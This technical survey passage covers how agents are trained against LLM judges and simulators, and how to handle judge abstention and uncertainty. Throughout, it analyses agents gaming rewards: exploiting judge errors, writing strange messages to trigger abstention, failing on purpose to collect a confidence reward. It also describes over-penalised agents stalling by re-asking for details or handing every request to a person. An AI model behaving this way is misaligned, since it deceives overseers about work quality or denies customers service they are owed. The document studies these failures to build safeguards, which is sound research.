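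After 16 training steps, the simulator ranked pairs of the policy's proposals correctly 72 per cent of the time. After 128 steps, its accuracy was 37 per cent, which is below chance. Only the proposals had changed, while the simulator and its records stayed the same. For example, the simulator predicted a clear gain from an optimiser change for a model family called NanoChat, but the real effect was a clear loss. By step 64, the share of NanoChat proposals that contained this change had risen from 30 to 79 per cent.

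This simulator had no abstention threshold, but one chosen at step 16 would have relied on rankings that later reversed. Developers could restore the guarantee by labeling new conversations from the current policy and recalibrating, but they would have to repeat this when the policy changes further. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee may fail in about one calibration round in ten.

### What an abstained episode should earn

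Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a successful refund conversation, 0 for a failed one, and 0.5 when the judge abstains. If the agent succeeds on 30 per cent of hard requests, finishing those conversations gives an average reward of 0.3. Writing something so strange that the judge abstains gives 0.5. Training will therefore teach the agent to write strange messages whenever a request is hard.

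A low reward for abstentions creates the opposite problem. Suppose that on another request the agent's usual approach earns 0.5 on average. An unfamiliar approach would earn 0.8, but the judge abstains on 40 per cent of the conversations that use it, regardless of how well they went. If the agent receives h whenever the judge abstains, the unfamiliar approach earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4h on average.

| Reward for an abstention, h | On the difficult request (0.3 for finishing) | Expected reward of the unfamiliar approach | Choice on the other request |
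|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Causes an abstention | 0.68 | Unfamiliar approach |
| 0.2 | Finishes | 0.56 | Unfamiliar approach |
| 0 | Finishes | 0.48 | Usual approach |
| −0.5 | Finishes | 0.28 | Usual approach |

A reward of 0.2 for abstention works for both requests, but it would fail on a request where the agent succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. Scoring an abstention as a failure removes the incentive to seek one on any request, but is enough to make the agent give up the better approach. MOReL's halt state goes further and makes abstention worse than any other outcome. This protects MOReL's lower bound, but makes the agent avoid everything unfamiliar to the judge or simulator.

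Developers can also cut the episode short without a penalty. Many methods for training language models compare several attempts at the same task with their average, and leaving an attempt out of the comparison amounts to giving it the average score. If four attempts end in a success (scored 1), two failures (scored 0) and an abstention, the average of the three scored attempts is 0.33. The success counts as +0.67, each failure as −0.33 and the abstention as 0. An abstention is then worth more on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the agent can't beat its own average by causing one. NEUBAY does something similar by using an estimate of the last state's value.

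With a neutral cut, the agent never learns that a new approach is useful if the judge abstains every time the agent tries it. To find out whether the approach is useful, the developers need an answer from another source.

### Proposing another action

Abstention is easy to handle during *look-ahead*, because the agent hasn't acted yet and can reconsider. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes WAC, a system in which a language model proposes several actions on a web page, a simulator predicts the result of each, and a judge scores the predictions. If no score reaches a threshold, WAC returns feedback to the model, which proposes new actions.

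WAC's threshold applies to how good the predicted result looks, not to how reliable the prediction is, so a confident but false prediction of success will pass. Repeating the search also gives the simulator more chances to be wrong. If it falsely predicts success for 5 per cent of bad actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad actions will pass is 40 per cent. The repeated purchase checks in *From Word to World* carry the same risk.

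### Asking a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B judges every case, GPT-3.5 judges the cases on which Mistral abstains, and GPT-4 judges the rest. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated only on the cases on which the cheaper judges abstained, and each gets a third of δ. With a target of 80 per cent agreement, a low-cost version of the cascade decided 78 per cent of cases for about a fifth of the price of using GPT-4 on everything.

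No judge in the cascade decides the remaining 22 per cent. In a separate check at a higher target, people also disagreed more about the undecided cases, with 82 per cent of annotators siding with the majority on average, compared with 90 per cent on the decided cases. A stronger judge can't settle a question on which people differ, so some of these abstentions reflect aleatoric uncertainty rather than a gap in the judge's knowledge.

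Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tried to send comparisons to a stronger judge only when the first judge lacked relevant knowledge. The first judge is a reward model, trained on 6,766 human preferences, that compares two answers and outputs a number without writing any reasoning. Its uncertainty score is close to 1 for pairs like those in its training data and rises as pairs become less similar to them. The reward model therefore decides between familiar kinds of answer even when the choice is close, and unfamiliar pairs go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers.

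As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of answer pairs.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
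| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42 per cent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave most of the benefit of using it for every pair. On RM-Bench, whose pairs are designed so that style misleads the judge, the reward model was confidently wrong more often, and accuracy remained six points below that of using DeepSeek-R1 for every pair.

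Xu and colleagues then used the combined judge to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. The chatbot's win rate was 28.1 per cent when it trained with the reward model alone, 29.8 per cent when 18 per cent of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1 because they were uncertain, and 28.5 per cent when a similar number went at random. Gaps of one or two points may be noise, because sending 6 per cent of pairs at random lowered the win rate to 26.5 per cent, and using a better judge on a few pairs should do little harm.

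Referring cases to a stronger judge solves the incentive problem for those cases, because the policy's reward depends on a real verdict instead of being fixed for abstention. But the stronger judge doesn't receive the cases where the weaker judge is confident and wrong, which are the ones that training rewards. Even if it did, it might make the same error.

### Running the real environment

A real outcome can correct errors that every available judge shares. Agents that write machine-learning programs are a natural test case, because running a program gives a reliable result but can take hours. The agent can simulate most programs and run only some.

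In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent called FOREAGENT that drafts ten programs at each step. A language model reads a description of the data, compares the programs in pairs and gives its confidence in each choice, with a threshold of 0.7. The agent runs only the predicted winner. The predictions are weak. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two programs 61.5 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent) and the best of five 31 per cent of the time (chance is 20 per cent). Running both programs and choosing by their scores on held-back training data identifies the better one 72 per cent of the time.

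Even a weak filter helped. Over five scientific tasks, FOREAGENT reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time the same agent needed without predictions, and the share of human competitors it beat was 6 per cent higher. A wrong prediction can waste a run or make the agent miss an idea, but it can't produce a false success, because the agent runs every program it keeps.

MLE-World, the simulator of program output by Ko and colleagues, also skips some of those runs. The agent drafts four candidates and uses their predicted outputs to select or write one program. If the probability of the predicted outcome is below a threshold, the agent runs the program. Otherwise it treats the predicted output as real. The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes and 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on the search method. Programs that fail usually crash within seconds, so checking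 a predicted failure is usually quick, whereas a successful program may train for hours.

Ko and colleagues chose these thresholds using trial runs, so they don't guarantee any particular error rate. Two other rules override the thresholds. The first is that a program with a new best predicted score is always run, even if the prediction is confident. The second is that a program is never run if the simulator predicts it will exceed the time limit. The second rule is risky because MLE-World predicts timeouts less accurately than any other outcome.

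With each of five search methods, the threshold reduced real execution time by 30 to 40 per cent. The agent's average percentile rank among human competitors rose with four methods and fell slightly with the fifth. Only one of these changes, a rise of 4.7 points with a standard error of 1.3, was clearly larger than the noise. Compared with a control that skipped runs at random, choosing by confidence reached a similar final score with 19 per cent less execution time, so the confidence score did identify runs that were safe to skip.

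Uncertainty can even count in a program's favour when a real run will follow. One of the five search methods adds a bonus for uncertainty because the simulator may have underrated the program. In a comparison that changed only this bonus during the improvement stage, the average percentile was 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 without it.

### Which cases to run

Confidence thresholds send uncertain cases to the real environment, but they can miss exploited errors because the simulator is often confident in them. Lin and colleagues therefore ignore uncertainty and test the proposals that the simulator rates highest. They pause training after steps 16, 40 and 64, run a batch of the current policy's top-rated proposals in the real environment, and add the results to the records that the simulator reads. They use 100 real experiments before training and 100 during it.

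The simulator's rankings then stayed between 61 and 69 per cent correct. After the first batch, the share of NanoChat proposals with the harmful optimiser change fell to 8 per cent, because the simulator's input now included the change's failed result. The table shows the average improvement from the policy's proposals on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, for three ways of choosing the second 100 experiments.

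| Second 100 experiments | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Top-rated proposals from the current policy | 17.1 |
| Random experiments, fixed before training | 14.8 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.8 |

All three versions used 200 experiments, so apart from chance, the differences come from which experiments were chosen. Random proposals from the current policy did worst, which is surprising because they come from the right distribution. Lin and colleagues suggest that a random sample can miss the overrated ideas that training is about to reinforce, or add misleading records. The advantage of the top-rated proposals fits the optimizer's curse, because the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high. MLE-World's rule of always running a new best prediction also protects against these overestimates.

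Real runs are affordable here only because there are so few of them. Lin and colleagues estimate that running every proposal in a typical training set-up would cost over 16 million dollars, while their method cost about 40,000 dollars in experiments and predictions. For the refund system, a test account would make real runs almost free, so the developers could try both the uncertain commands and those with the highest simulated scores. Simulated customers are harder to check, because observing the real outcome requires a real customer.

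### Do models know when to abstain?

All of these methods need a score that is lower when the model is wrong, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) estimated whether agents had completed tasks in software engineering and business systems. One method, based on a second model's word probabilities, looked well calibrated, but its scores barely separated successes from failures. The agents completed about 39 per cent of the business tasks, so a judge that always answered "39 per cent" would be calibrated on average, but no threshold could separate the successes from the failures.

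Their own method splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims. A language model estimates the probability that each is true from the record of the run, and the product of these probabilities is the final confidence. If the refund agent applied the right rule with probability 0.95, paid the right amount with probability 0.90 and updated the order with probability 0.60, the result is 0.51. A single doubtful step can therefore lower the confidence in a conversation that otherwise looks fine. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims fail independently. The method had the lowest calibration error on all three benchmarks tested. It needs no labelled cases, but without them it can't offer a guarantee.

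Training can improve an agent's confidence in its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in ALFWorld. At every step, the agent states a confidence c that it will complete the task. If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it receives an extra reward of 1 − (c − Y)². When the true chance of success is p, the average of this reward is

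1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p, so the agent does best by reporting its real chances.

The weight of this reward matters for much the same reason as the size of the reward for abstaining. An agent that is certain to fail can predict its result perfectly. With equal weights, an agent that reports its true chance of success, p, gets an average total of 1 + p² from the rewards for success and accurate confidence, so a higher chance of success always raises this total. If accurate confidence counted double, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of success would average 1.88, but could get 2 by failing on purpose and predicting the failure. Hathidara used equal weights, apart from small extra terms, and the agents' success rate stayed at about 20 per cent.

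After training, the average gap between confidence and outcomes fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agents learning that success is rare, which lowered their average confidence from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. But they also became better at telling successes from failures. Of the 10 per cent of early steps with the highest confidence, 56 to 66 per cent belonged to successful attempts, up from 49 per cent before training.

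The improvement was mainly in recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training made no clear difference in ALFWorld. In text games it helped during the first three steps, then the gain faded. The shop could use such a score to decide at the start which refund requests to hand to a person. The score would be much less useful for deciding which simulated attempts to halt, because training compares attempts at the same request, and they would all have nearly the same score.

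## Does acting on the uncertainty signal give better agents and answers?

Penalizing uncertainty has helped developers choose among language models' finished answers, but nobody seems to have tested the full MOPO method with a language-model simulator. Such a test would need a language model that generates the next states, a measure of disagreement among its samples or among several models, and a policy that trains or plans on the simulated reward minus a penalty for that disagreement. The closest experiments use another kind of simulator, score finished answers without simulating anything, or correct the simulator with real outcomes.

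Results from other simulators are somewhat encouraging. Wen and colleagues used the Lucid World Model's trust estimate for each simulated step to discount the returns that followed. In one navigation task, using these estimates cut the steps to the goal from 362 to 190.

### An agent that checks its uncertainty before acting

The nearest experiment on language-model agents comes from Mohajer Hamidi, Ye and Plataniotis, in *DreamPhase*. Their agent imagines several futures before it acts, and follows the best one only if its uncertainty is low. Papernotes' *DreamPhase*, a summary of the paper, describes four steps:

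1. A small network compresses the current web page into a list of numbers, predicts how an action would change them, and decodes the result into a new page.
2. The policy, a language model that keeps its original weights, proposes the actions for several imagined futures.
3. Each future gets the score G − βu, where G is its estimated return, u is the uncertainty and β sets the strength of the penalty.
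4. If u is below a threshold for the top-scoring future, the system adds a short note about that plan to the policy's prompt. Otherwise the policy acts on the real history alone.

To estimate u, DreamPhase runs the policy several times with random parts of its network switched off and compares the probabilities each run gives to the actions. u is approximately the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate runs. Suppose there are two possible actions, and one run gives "buy" a 90 per cent chance while another gives it 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, and u is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both runs give "buy" 50 per cent, u is 0 because their probabilities are the same, even though neither action is favoured.

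The signal u measures doubt about which action to take, so it is close to zero when every run of the policy favours issuing a refund, even if the simulator wrongly predicts that the refund will go through without an order number. DreamPhase therefore differs from MOPO in its signal as well as in its simulator, which isn't a language model.

On the shopping tasks in WebShop, DreamPhase made 9.3 calls to the site per episode, compared with 39.8 for ARMAP-M, an agent that searches by trying actions on the real site. Its success rate was slightly higher, at 61.8 per cent against 60.2. Irreversible actions, such as purchases, fell about fivefold on WebShop and by a factor of 4.9 on the household tasks in ALFWorld. But total WebShop calls fell by a factor of 4.3, so most of the fivefold drop there is what one would expect from making fewer calls.

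Papernotes also reports an average score of 50.1 over eight tasks, against 42.3 for ARMAP-M. None of these comparisons includes a version of DreamPhase without the uncertainty term, so we can't tell how much the penalty or the threshold contributed. The gains could come from the simulator, the value estimates or the notes in the prompt.

The paper's theory shows why the threshold matters. It bounds the total loss over T steps by C√(Tε) + BρT, where ε measures the simulator's one-step error, ρ is the rate at which the uncertainty check fails, and B and C are constants. The second term grows linearly with T, so on long tasks even a small failure rate can account for most of the possible loss.

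### A penalty on unfamiliar answers

The evidence on selecting answers is better because one experiment, in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), varied only the penalty. It used best-of-N with a reward model as the judge.

They first sampled a language model's answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for those answers. The predictor does this well for typical answers and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error α can serve as an uncertainty signal. The system picks the answer with the highest value of

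reward − λα.

The method, called caution, needs no ensemble or labelled answers. Its signal is distance from familiar text, so it does not directly measure disagreement.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BBH-Hard contains reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

| How the system selects an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
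|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by almost 10 points at N = 512. The gain was 1.8 points compared with the reward model at its best N, which a developer could find only by checking answers.

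The BBH-Hard results are better evidence about the reward model than about the penalty. The reward model's accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent as N grew, so the answers it scored highest were almost always wrong. Subtracting the penalty recovered some of the loss, but selecting by the penalty alone was twice as accurate as combining the two. A penalty can steer selection away from some of a judge's mistakes, but it can't make the judge's remaining preferences informative. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model to the penalty improved accuracy by less than a point.

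With the penalty alone, the system picks the most typical candidate. Since the tests included N = 1, a random answer to BBH-Hard was right at most 17.3 per cent of the time, so typicality was a modest sign of correctness. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format first among 1,000 candidates, but with the penalty it ranked 996th. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring answers in the right format.

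When the predictor was trained on features from a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately, but answer accuracy was slightly lower, at 78.4 to 80.2 per cent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for smaller predictors. According to Yu, Wu and Block, a predictor that is too good also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them.

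The answering model had only 3 billion parameters, and the main reward model, OASST, was even smaller. A stronger judge might make fewer errors for a penalty to correct. The model that generated the candidates was also fixed, so it could not learn which wrong answers look typical.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Developers can also reduce exploitation by optimising less, without estimating the uncertainty of each answer. Suppose the refund agent drafts replies whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The judge scores them perfectly, except that the replies in its top 5 per cent are worthless. Best-of-N then gives an average true quality of

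N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1).

This is 0.45 for a single reply, 0.62 for the best of four, 0.52 for the best of ten and 0.07 for the best of fifty. With fifty replies to choose from, a judge that scores 95 per cent of replies correctly is almost useless, because the top score nearly always goes to one of the 5 per cent it misjudges.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as N, the number of candidate answers, grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that point using a sample of answers that have both judge scores and true scores. It can also tune a softer rule that picks one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The score has no influence when λ is 0, and the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows.

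In a test like the example above, where the judge was misleading about the top 5 per cent of answers, the tuned soft rule gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. In a second test, the judges were 44-million-parameter reward models trained on preferences in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Tuning again avoided the decline in quality. If a judge always gave worse answers higher scores, the best λ would be 0, which means ignoring the judge.

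HedgeTune needs true scores, but only for a one-time calibration. It also sets one value for all answers, so it can't pick out the suspicious ones.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how much any one answer can gain from a high score. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each sampled answer the weight

w = max(0, (score − t)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and t makes the average weight 1. It then picks an answer at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. In the refund example with β = 0.1, replies scoring below 0.55 get no weight, and the top score gets a weight of about 4.5. The worthless replies win 21 per cent of the time and average quality is about 0.65, however many replies the agent drafts.

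The paper also compares the two methods' guarantees. Let ε² be the judge's mean squared error on ordinary answers, and let C measure how rare good answers are. If the language model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, C is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N loses at most about

C/N + ε√N

compared with always giving a good answer. The first term shrinks as more candidates make a good one likely to appear, while the second grows as the search finds rarer errors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.20 at N = 100, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1 at 10,000. For InferenceTimePessimism with the best β, the limit is ε√C = 0.03 once N is large enough, and it doesn't rise again. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same information can do much better in the worst case.

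The experiments gave smaller gains. With 8,192 candidates from the small model Phi-3-Mini and OASST as the judge, best-of-N reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 per cent relative to a single answer, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9 per cent. Across 12 task-judge pairs, the cautious method had the higher average in 8, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did slightly better on GSM8K. The results are also for the best β in each case, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

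### Correcting the simulator with real tasks

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing experiment in one respect, because its agents train on a language model's predictions. The agents were trained to write data-science programs. A language model built on the same base model as the agent predicted how well each program would do, and that prediction supplied the reward.

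The paper splits the simulator's error into bias, which stays the same when the prediction is repeated, and random noise. Its analysis shows that bias limits the agent's performance no matter how much more it trains. To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues run the programs for about a tenth of the tasks and fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. The curve can never slope downwards, so it can correct scores that are too high but can't reverse a wrong ranking. If the simulator gives worse programs higher scores, the best the curve can do is give all the programs the same score.

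The remaining gap between corrected and real scores serves as the uncertainty signal. Each real task gets the weight

1 + current squared error / squared error after a warm-up,

while each simulated task gets a weight of 1. With 10 real and 90 simulated tasks, the real ones carry 18 per cent of the total weight after the warm-up. If the squared error becomes ten times as large, they carry 55 per cent. Training was three to four times faster than with real runs alone and produced better agents. The signal covers the whole batch, however, so it doesn't discourage the policy from a particular kind of program that the simulator overrates. Lin and colleagues, whose simulator came to prefer worse proposals, instead add real results to the records it reads, which can change its ranking.

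*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOOST, a method that learns how much to trust each simulated rollout. BOOST takes the first two steps of a recorded interaction and has one language model play both the agent and its environment for the rest. A small network gives every real and simulated rollout a weight. BOOST alternates between training the agent on the weighted rollouts and adjusting the rollout weights to improve the agent's performance on a few real tasks set aside for this purpose.

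The table shows the average rewards with little real data, using one of the two training algorithms tested. The tasks are online shopping, selling cars and a game of twenty questions, and each has its own reward scale.

| Training data | Shopping | Car sales | Twenty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rollouts | 0.24 | 26.7 | 1.01 |
| Real and simulated, equal weights | 0.23 | 31.1 | 1.01 |
| Same, without simulated rollouts that the generator judged failures | 0.25 | 20.1 | 2.18 |
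| Same, with weights from Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.23 | 19.9 | 1.06 |
| Real rollouts with learned weights | 0.32 | 36.3 | 2.90 |
| One learned weight for each source | 0.35 | 41.6 | 2.80 |
| BOOST | 0.40 | 40.9 | 3.46 |

In car sales, filtering or weighting the simulated rollouts by a language model's verdicts made the agent worse than using them all equally. Learned weights worked much better. Part of their advantage may come from extra data, because BOOST also trains the agent directly on the tasks it set aside, which came from the same categories as the test tasks. The version with one learned weight per source used the same tasks, so BOOST's advantage over it is a fairer measure of what weighting individual rollouts adds.

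Simulated data also mattered less when real data was plentiful. In the game Twenty Questions, with ten times as much data, the agent scored 3.48 with BOOST and 3.83 with learned weights on real rollouts alone.

BOOST tended to give lower weights to simulated rollouts that were farther from the real data, but the correlations were only −0.10, −0.26 and −0.49. Distance therefore accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in weights, and a penalty based on it would have missed most of what made a simulated rollout useful.

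### Why a good detector may not be enough

A detector's error rate on single plans is a poor guide to how reliable it will be in a search. The earlier two judges, whose errors correlate at 0.26, each pass 10 per cent of bad plans, and 3.3 per cent get past both. If the judges' mistakes are independent from plan to plan, the chance that at least one of n bad plans gets past both is 1 − (1 − 0.033)ⁿ.

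| Bad plans in the pool | One judge | Two judges, correlation 0.26 | Two independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 29% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 63% |

The chance that the agent then picks a bad plan depends on how many good plans also pass. Suppose it chooses at random among the plans that both judges pass. If 9 good plans pass and the pool also contains 90 bad ones, about 3 bad plans pass on average, and the agent picks one of them about a quarter of the time. On a harder task, where only one good plan passes and the pool contains 99 bad ones, the agent picks a bad plan 71 per cent of the time. When the judges give graded scores, the agent picks a bad plan if even one has the highest score. In reality, plans from the same agent resemble each other, so false agreement would occur in fewer pools but affect several plans at once.

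Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend this argument to numerical scores. Write judge j's error as c + uⱼ, where c is the part that all judges share and uⱼ is the judge's own part. With J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement depends only on u, and averaging leaves c unchanged. The average can therefore have a large error even when disagreement is low, because c is shared. When disagreement is high, the average can still be nearly right if c is small and averaging cancels most of u.

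As with pass-or-fail verdicts, the developers cannot calculate c from the scores alone, so they need an outside measure of quality. If they use a single stronger judge, its random errors look like an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by comparing the panel with two outside measures whose errors are independent, such as a database check and a judge from outside the panel.

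They also prove that, leaving aside any constant offset, choosing the best of K candidates overstates quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the judges' average score, assuming that error is normally distributed. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is shared among all the judges, then with K = 100 the bound is 3.03 points for one judge and 2.25 for four, and it stays above 1.92 however many judges are added. The bound also holds for a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if those scores don't help it find the judges' errors. A policy in training violates that condition when it learns what the judges overrate.

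Combining the scores more cautiously doesn't remove a shared error either. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are special cases or approximations of

cautious reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a judge's or model's score and β is the strength of the term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. In the earlier example, three simulators scored an immediate refund at 1.00, 0.90 and 0.20. A very large β gives their average, 0.70. The result is 0.56 at β = 0.5, 0.31 at β = 0.1, and close to the lowest score, 0.20, when β is tiny. A policy that is free to move far from its starting point therefore gets the more cautious reward. But if the third simulator had also been wrong and given 0.95, the result would stay between 0.90 and 1.00 for every β. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model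 Alignment* (2026) proves a related limit for larger ensembles. If the members share a bias, adding more of them leads to the policy that best suits the biased average.

### Training a policy to produce agreement

A penalty on disagreement trains the policy to avoid situations where the judges or simulators differ. The policy can do this by acting correctly or by making mistakes that they all accept. Average disagreement falls either way, so a drop during training isn't evidence that the policy has improved.

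One experiment shows that using several different judges doesn't necessarily prevent such shared mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without using the correct answers. Four language models, including the one being trained, read each solution, and the reward was the average log probability they gave to answering "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising.

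The experiment had no separate penalty for disagreement, but averaging logarithms already lowers the reward when one judge strongly dissents. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99 per cent and the fourth gives it 1 per cent, the reward is −1.16, lower than the −0.69 that results if all four give it 50 per cent. A reward that keeps rising therefore suggests that the model wasn't getting high scores from some judges and very low ones from another, so an extra penalty on disagreement might not have stopped the decline.

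Rewarding agreement among the policy's own samples affects the uncertainty signal more directly. Suppose the policy answers each of 100 questions many times, and training rewards whichever answer is most common. On 70 questions, 60 per cent of its answers are right. On the other 30 questions, 60 per cent of its answers are the same wrong answer and the rest are right. Average accuracy is 54 per cent. If training continues until every sample matches the original majority, accuracy rises to 70 per cent. But the entropy on every question falls from 0.67 to 0, so repeated sampling can no longer distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones.

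A developer can avoid this particular problem by measuring disagreement with models that aren't involved in the training. These models' answers still depend on the questions and plans the policy gives them, so the developer also needs some real outcomes to check whether agreement is still as reliable a sign of accuracy as it was before.

### The cost of too much pessimism

Too strong a penalty also rejects good answers. In the caution experiment, final accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.2 per cent without a penalty to 81.0 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8 per cent with the penalty alone. The loss was small over a wide range of settings, but the best setting depended on the judge. On BBH-Hard, where the judge did more harm than good, the penalty alone worked best.

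Penalizing unfamiliar answers does the most harm when the right answer is unusual. A language model might solve a hard problem in 5 of 512 attempts by a method it rarely uses. Selecting the most typical attempt would usually miss all five correct ones, though a good judge would find them. Yu, Wu and Block similarly criticize InferenceTimePessimism, which penalizes unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They consider it too conservative in practice because it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

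Discarding simulated data leaves less to learn from. The analysis behind BOOST measures the effective amount of data as 1/Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. A thousand equally weighted rollouts count as 1,000. If a filter keeps only 250 of them, the effective amount falls to 250, and the part of the error bound due to limited data doubles. The filter has to improve the average quality of the data enough to make up for this, and in car sales the filter based on the generator's own verdicts did not.

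Over-penalised agents can look safe during training. In Zymla and colleagues' robot experiments, stronger penalties reduced uncertainty but also lowered the simulated task reward, and the robot in the earlier study stood still when the penalty was too strong. A refund agent could do the equivalent by asking for the order number again or passing every request to a person. The logs contain many examples of both, so the simulators' predictions would agree and the penalty would be small. Developers would notice the problem only by counting how many customers got the refunds they were due.
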